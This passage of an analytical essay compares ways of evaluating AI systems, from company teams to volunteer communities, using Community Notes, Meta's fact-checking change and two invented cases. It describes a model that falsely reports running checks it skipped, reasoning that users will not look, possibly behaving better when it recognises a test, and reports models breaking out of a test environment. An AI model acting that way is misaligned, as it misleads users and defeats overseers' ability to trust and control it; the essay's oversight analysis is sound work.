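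Suppressing a good note takes less sophistication. Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of the channel's claims. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. Protecting against both suppression and promotion at once is hard. Laprevotte proposes approving a note when its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X approved earlier. In tests on past data, this cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

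Arenas have less protection, because a vote counts without support from people with other views. Selvam and colleagues cite research showing that strategic voting can inflate a model's rank. Hiding the models' names helps only if voters cannot recognise a model from its answers. A prediction market is harder to distort for long, since anyone who spots a false price can profit by correcting it. But a developer facing a large fine might still accept losing $1,609 to move a thinly traded price, and it could also try to manipulate the vote that settles the market.

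Markets make the best use of expertise, because a toxicologist who knows that the price is wrong can move it alone if she has money to bet. On Community Notes she has one rating, which counts as much as anyone else's after the adjustment for viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose past ratings best match the quality estimates derived from everyone's ratings. On widely rated notes, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. But it measures quality by the crowd's own estimate, so an expert who is right when most people are wrong would lose influence.

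Arena voters know what they wanted from an answer, so they are good judges of whether it was useful. They are much worse at noticing a wrong drug dose in a well-written paragraph. None of these crowds could safely judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, because asking them would mean publishing the instructions.

Community Notes tends not to show notes on contested questions. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites evidence that accurate notes are less likely to win approval on more polarising subjects. This protects users from one-sided verdicts, but it also leaves a false claim uncorrected if one side is attached to it. An arena still picks a winner on contested questions, and a model may gain votes by telling people what they already believe.

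Evans and colleagues suggest that when evaluators cannot settle a question, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they should penalise a system for claiming certainty but allow it to express a tentative view. A prediction market can't settle such a question either, because no event will resolve it for everyone. Traders could bet on what a named panel of economists will conclude, but the panel would then be the evaluator.

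## The same two cases under each form

A body that handles one kind of question well may be useless for another, so the forms are easiest to compare when they all judge the same cases. Both cases below are invented.

A developer plans to release a model in six weeks. In about 3% of long test tasks, the model tells the user that it ran a check it had skipped. In some of those runs, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is unlikely to look. The developer doesn't know whether more training would remove the habit or only teach the model to hide it, and someone has to decide whether the model can be released.

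In the other case, a popular chatbot falsely tells people who ask about a physiotherapist that she lost her licence for defrauding patients. The accusation appears in about 5% of conversations about her, so someone who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. She finds out when a patient cancels, and she complains.

### The model that may deceive its users

The developer's own evaluation team has the best evidence. It can read the model's reasoning, test earlier versions to find out when the behaviour began, and rerun the tasks overnight. The company's leaders could decide within days, and they can delay the launch or order more training immediately. Their most likely error is to release the model on weak evidence. OpenAI's published framework sets no pass/fail threshold for deception, and executives with a launch date to meet may well decide that 3% is tolerable. Companies don't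 always release a model in such cases, though, and OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

An embedded evaluator could see much of the same material if the contract allowed it. Transluce has six weeks for its pilot at OpenAI, so a report before launch is feasible. The developer could read that report and release the model anyway. The evaluator's most likely failure is publishing an inconclusive finding that people mistake for reassurance, especially if the company withheld the training runs in which the habit first appeared.

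A licensed verifier under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme would have a stronger claim to those training runs, because an arbitrator could order the developer to hand them over. A regulator would then decide what to do about the findings. But writing a plan, settling a dispute over access and retesting the model would probably take longer than six weeks, so the regulator would decide after the launch unless the law made the developer wait.

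Certifiers from the existing standards system would mostly examine paperwork. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for alarming test results, so a company could make a bad decision, document it carefully and still pass. The EU's AI Act does not require notified bodies to assess general-purpose models. CAISI, the testing centre inside the US standards agency, could test the model itself if the developer agreed, but it couldn't stop the launch.

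Volunteers would get the model on launch day. They might discover the false claims within hours, since thousands of people would give it long tasks, but by then some users would have relied on checks that never ran. An arena could show the model to voters earlier under a code name. That might make things worse, because a voter who reads that every check passed can't easily tell whether it did and may prefer the more confident answer.

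### The false accusation

The company that runs the chatbot can look up the conversation, repeat the question a few hundred times and add a filter the same afternoon. It probably won't do so for the physiotherapist straight away, because software will sort her complaint before any person reads it. The most likely error is that nobody investigates, as happened with the Scottish councillor's complaint about a faked video, even after she appealed to Meta. Another possible error is a hurried filter that blocks the physiotherapist's name, which would also stop the chatbot from giving out her clinic's address or answering questions about anyone else with the same name.

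An appeal body would need the company's log and her entry in the professional register. It could confirm from the register within minutes that the accusation is false. Deciding whether the accusation was negligent, in the sense Evans and colleagues proposed, would take longer because the body would have to put the same question to comparable chatbots. A body like those under the EU's Digital Services Act would normally have 90 days to decide.

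The Oversight Board's model would serve her badly. The Board decided about 1 in 8,000 of the appeals it received in 2023, so its most likely error here would be never hearing her case. A ruling in her favour would also be hard to enforce. To confirm that the accusation appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about her, someone would have to run about 3,000 of them without seeing it.

METR and similar evaluators don't take complaints from individuals. A licensed verifier would be more likely to measure how often the chatbot falsely accuses private citizens of crimes. That could help many people in her position, but nobody would rule on her case. An ISO auditor might check at the next yearly visit that the company had logged her complaint and answered it on time, and could easily mistake a prompt reply for a solved problem.

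Volunteers can consult the register too, without asking the company's permission. They would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the accusation at least once. People would gladly do that for a celebrity, but perhaps nobody would for a physiotherapist. Publishing the case would also spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. The company could ignore whatever the volunteers concluded.

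### How the forms compare

The table splits new organisations into evaluators and appeal bodies, because they did so differently on the two cases.

| | Company unit | New evaluator | New appeal body | Standards or certification body | Open community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything | Whatever the developer or the law allows | The company's file on each case | Documents, interviews and samples; sometimes the model | What the public can see |
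| Expertise | Strong on its own models | Strong, but few people | Strong on rules and context, weak on how models work | Strong on procedure, weak on new designs | Broad but uneven |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | Months | Months for an audit, years for a new standard | Minutes to months, or never |
| Volume | Millions of complaints, using software | A few systems a year | Dozens to tens of thousands of cases a year | Many companies, few models | High for popular subjects |
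| Independence | Low | Partial | Good in a single case, weaker over years | Partial when the client pays | High in a large community |
| Public legitimacy | Low | Mostly untested | Moderate | Moderate | Disputed |
| Remedy | Can stop a release or change the model | A published report | An order in one case, advice on the rest | Loss of a certificate; a regulator can ban sales | Publicity |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Evaluators such as METR are rated "partial" on independence because a developer can end their access, even though they take no fee from the developers they examine. A law that guaranteed access would justify a higher rating.

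"High" independence for large communities also needs a qualification, because few of their members may be active. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of contributors to X's Community Notes wrote about 58% of the notes. Someone who wanted to influence which posts get a note would have to win over far fewer people than the total membership, although other contributors still have to approve each note.

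Public legitimacy, meaning that people who dislike a verdict still accept the body's right to give it, is the hardest row to fill in. In a survey by Fathom that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans would leave developing AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts". Fathom promotes licensed verifiers, so it had an interest in that answer. Professional fact-checkers are independent experts too. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) describes their work as generally very accurate, but cites research in which users saw them as biased and found community notes more trustworthy. People may like expert judges in general more than any particular expert who rules against them.

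### Meta's replacement of fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. This is a clear real-world example of a company replacing one form of evaluation with another.

Meta had worked with fact-checking organisations since December 2016. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of user notes in different languages, explains that each partner had to be verified by the International Fact-Checking Network or belong to a European equivalent. When a partner rated a post "False", "Altered" or "Partly False", Meta attached the fact-check and showed the post to fewer people.

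According to PBS's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, Meta said that the experts had biases of their own, that too much content ended up being checked, and that notes had worked on X. Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" but conceded that the change would probably mean more "bad stuff".

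There was also a reasonable argument about scale. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) counts only 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. Users can look at far more posts than these projects can, including in places with few professional fact-checkers.

In *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*, Platformer accepted that Zuckerberg was frustrated with error-prone moderation software, but thought he also feared retribution from Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. In *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, it criticised the company for no longer limiting the reach of false posts in the United States. A user note adds context to a post but does not reduce its reach, so Meta changed the remedy at the same time as the evaluator. This makes it hard to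 tell which change caused any later effect.

Meta may also have weakened the evidence that its new system depends on, because people who write notes often rely on professional fact-checks. Meta had been one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations, and nearly 8% of them depended on it almost entirely. In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 30% of respondents expected to publish less because of Meta's decision, 29% expected to cut jobs, and 8% thought they might close.

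The new system started slowly. *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that by September 2025 more than 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6%, or about 900. That is very few for Facebook, Instagram and Threads together. The low publication rate isn't necessarily bad, since it partly reflects the requirement that people who usually disagree both find a note helpful.

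Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked. A much smaller share carried a note than the 20.5% it found on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme.

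Both statements can be true if users add notes to different posts than professionals would choose. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* found that note writers often pick lower-risk targets such as scams. The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of how well notes replace fact-checks. A more useful measure would be how many people saw a false post before and after the switch, and how many of them saw a correction. According to Dataconomy, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, asked Meta to track the reach of corrected posts, publish its data on notes, and reconsider ending fact-checking.

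Evidence from X's Community Notes gives some idea of what to expect. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) cites findings that the notes perform worse than expert checks in many cases. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) suggests that they don't change the habits of the people they correct either.

Meta has not made the switch everywhere. Turner reported that the Oversight Board had agreed to advise on expanding notes to other countries. In March 2026 the Board faulted Meta over the expansion, according to a CNET headline in finanzen.at's *Meta Platforms Aktie* (2026). In a report on its European services, updated in June 2026, Meta said it was still evaluating whether its January 2025 changes should apply there.

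Meta chose the scoring method for its Community Notes system and decided that a note would carry no penalty. Those choices affect the outcome as much as any contributor does, but Meta's September 2026 page, *Community Notes*, presents the system as a way for the company to avoid being an arbiter of truth.

### Capturing a standard of truth

A company that doesn't want to be an arbiter of truth has a point, because whoever controls such an arbiter can use it for censorship. Evans and colleagues compare the danger to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They think the most harmful standards would prevent people from discovering and correcting errors.

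In this account, capture could begin when a government or party appoints sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that rules on disputed statements. Those judges declare a politically convenient claim true. Later panels follow the precedent, or use AI systems that the same body has already approved as truthful. The error can then persist for years, even after the people who made it have left.

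A captured body that adjudicates can censor statements one at a time, and each ruling leaves a record that someone can challenge. A captured certifier could do more damage by refusing to approve any model that doesn't repeat the official view, so that developers train their models to repeat it. Users would then get the same view from every chatbot, with no deleted statement to notice and no ruling to appeal.

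The same test can serve safety or censorship. For example, the Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe requires chatbots to refuse a set of forbidden questions. This is a safety test if the questions are about making nerve gas and censorship if they are about a massacre that the government denies, but the pass mark and the auditor's procedure could be identical in both cases.

Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A system could say that the adjudicator would probably consider its next statement false, then make the statement so that people can reassess it. They treat a ban on expressing an opinion, even with caveats, as a warning sign. This rule protects scientific and political dissent well but would serve the physiotherapist poorly. She would still lose patients if a system said, "The adjudicator disagrees, but she defrauded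 her patients." The rule needs an exception for damaging factual claims about private individuals, and a politician would be tempted to stretch that exception to cover himself.

They also want rulings to rest on outside evidence, so that new evidence can overturn them. Wikipedia comes closest, since any editor can reopen a question when a new source appears. But its editors rely on published sources, so a government that controls the press can influence the articles without interfering with Wikipedia directly. A standards body must draft and vote again to correct an error. An appeal panel can change its mind sooner, unless it leaves most cases to software trained on its old rulings. Company units can revise a rule overnight, for good or bad reasons. If Platformer was right about Zuckerberg's motives, a change of president was enough to alter how Meta judges what is true, without any new law.

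Evans and colleagues hope that having several bodies will protect against capture. Whether it does depends on how the bodies' verdicts are combined. Suppose there are three adjudicators, and a censor has a 10% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others.

| Who must agree before a statement is punished | Chance that the censor can punish it |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% |
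| At least two | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

Requiring all three adjudicators to agree nearly defeats the censor, but it helps a dishonest developer, who then needs to capture only one of them to escape every penalty. If the developer also has a 10% chance of capturing each adjudicator, it succeeds 27% of the time. A two-out-of-three rule limits the censor and the developer to a 2.8% chance each. These figures don't hold if one government appoints all three bodies, or if they all rely on the same funder or the same AI system to check facts.

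Decentralisation, another of their safeguards, protects large communities better than small ones, as the capture of Croatian Wikipedia showed. It also protects less when one company runs the scoring formula, as X does.

Evans and colleagues also want barriers that stop standards for AI from restricting what people may say. They imagine a society that expects people to have their AI assistants vouch for everything they say. A person whose assistant refused to vouch for an unpopular claim might struggle to get a hearing, even though nobody had banned human speech. None of the four forms prevents this by its structure. A law would have to limit what a ruling about an AI system can be used for, whichever body made it.

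### Dividing the work between forms

Few of the proposals for evaluating AI rely on a single form, and there is a little evidence about what people think of combining forms. In 2026 Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Smith, McKenzie and Jones prepared a report for the study at Virginia State University.

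Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents to the Virginia survey rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms "at least as favorably" as IVOs alone for catching real harms. They thought IVOs were useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They also considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification.

This is thin support for mixed arrangements. "At least as favorably" could mean a tie, and Kalkar and colleagues don't report the number of respondents or the size of any difference. The survey measured opinions about institutions that mostly don't exist yet, not how many harms they caught. Its result also doesn't apply to combinations without IVOs. The account isn't entirely independent, because one of Kalkar's co-authors, Gabriella Waters, was the first director of the centre that produced the survey,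 according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*.

The stronger argument for mixing forms is that the body with the best evidence was not the most independent one in either case. Collecting evidence, judging it, ordering a remedy and hearing appeals are separate jobs that different bodies can do. But information tends to get lost each time one body passes a case to another.

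For the unreleased model, the company's team could run the first tests and give the results to an embedded evaluator, who would repeat some tests and add others. The results would omit anything the team hadn't written down, such as an engineer's suspicion that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, though interviews can recover some of this. The company may also choose which transcripts to pass on. Smith, McKenzie and Jones describe an evaluation limited to what a developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

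Shared evidence also makes a second opinion less valuable than it looks. If the company's team and the evaluator each miss a deceptive model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But they will tend to miss the same models if they work from the same selected transcripts, and the figure could stay close to 20%. An outside evaluator therefore needs to generate some evidence of its own, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did by taking their own pollution readings.

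The evaluator would then report to a body that can stop the release, such as a board committee or the EU AI Office, and that body needs the unredacted report. Each may also rely on the other to judge whether the model is safe. The evaluator may describe a risk without saying whether it is acceptable, because that is the regulator's job, while the regulator assumes the evaluator would have sounded more worried if the model were unsafe.

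Buyers and the public lose the most detail. A finding that the model reports honestly on coding tasks doesn't show that it will do so when summarising medical records, but an advertisement may reduce the finding to "independently verified". The public statement that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help only if people read the limits as well as the result.

Some information should not be shared with everyone involved. Kalkar and colleagues would keep findings from the administrator that assigns and pays verifiers, so that it can't favour those who reach convenient conclusions. The physiotherapist may also not want volunteers to read about the accusation. The company's staff could handle her complaint first and an outside panel could hear appeals, as long as the company preserved the log and the version of the chatbot that produced the answer.

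If hundreds of people made similar complaints, the panel could pass anonymous summaries to evaluators, who could build a test for invented crimes and give it to certifiers. Removing names protects the victims but may also hide why the chatbot made the error. For example, it may have confused the physiotherapist with another of the same name who did commit fraud. A test that used made-up names would not reproduce that mistake, so a few vetted evaluators would need to see the original cases.

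The job of stopping a test that has gone wrong is hard to split between organisations. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, no outside body could have decided in time whether to stop the test. Whoever is watching such a test needs the authority to shut it down immediately, and an outside evaluator can check beforehand that someone has that authority.
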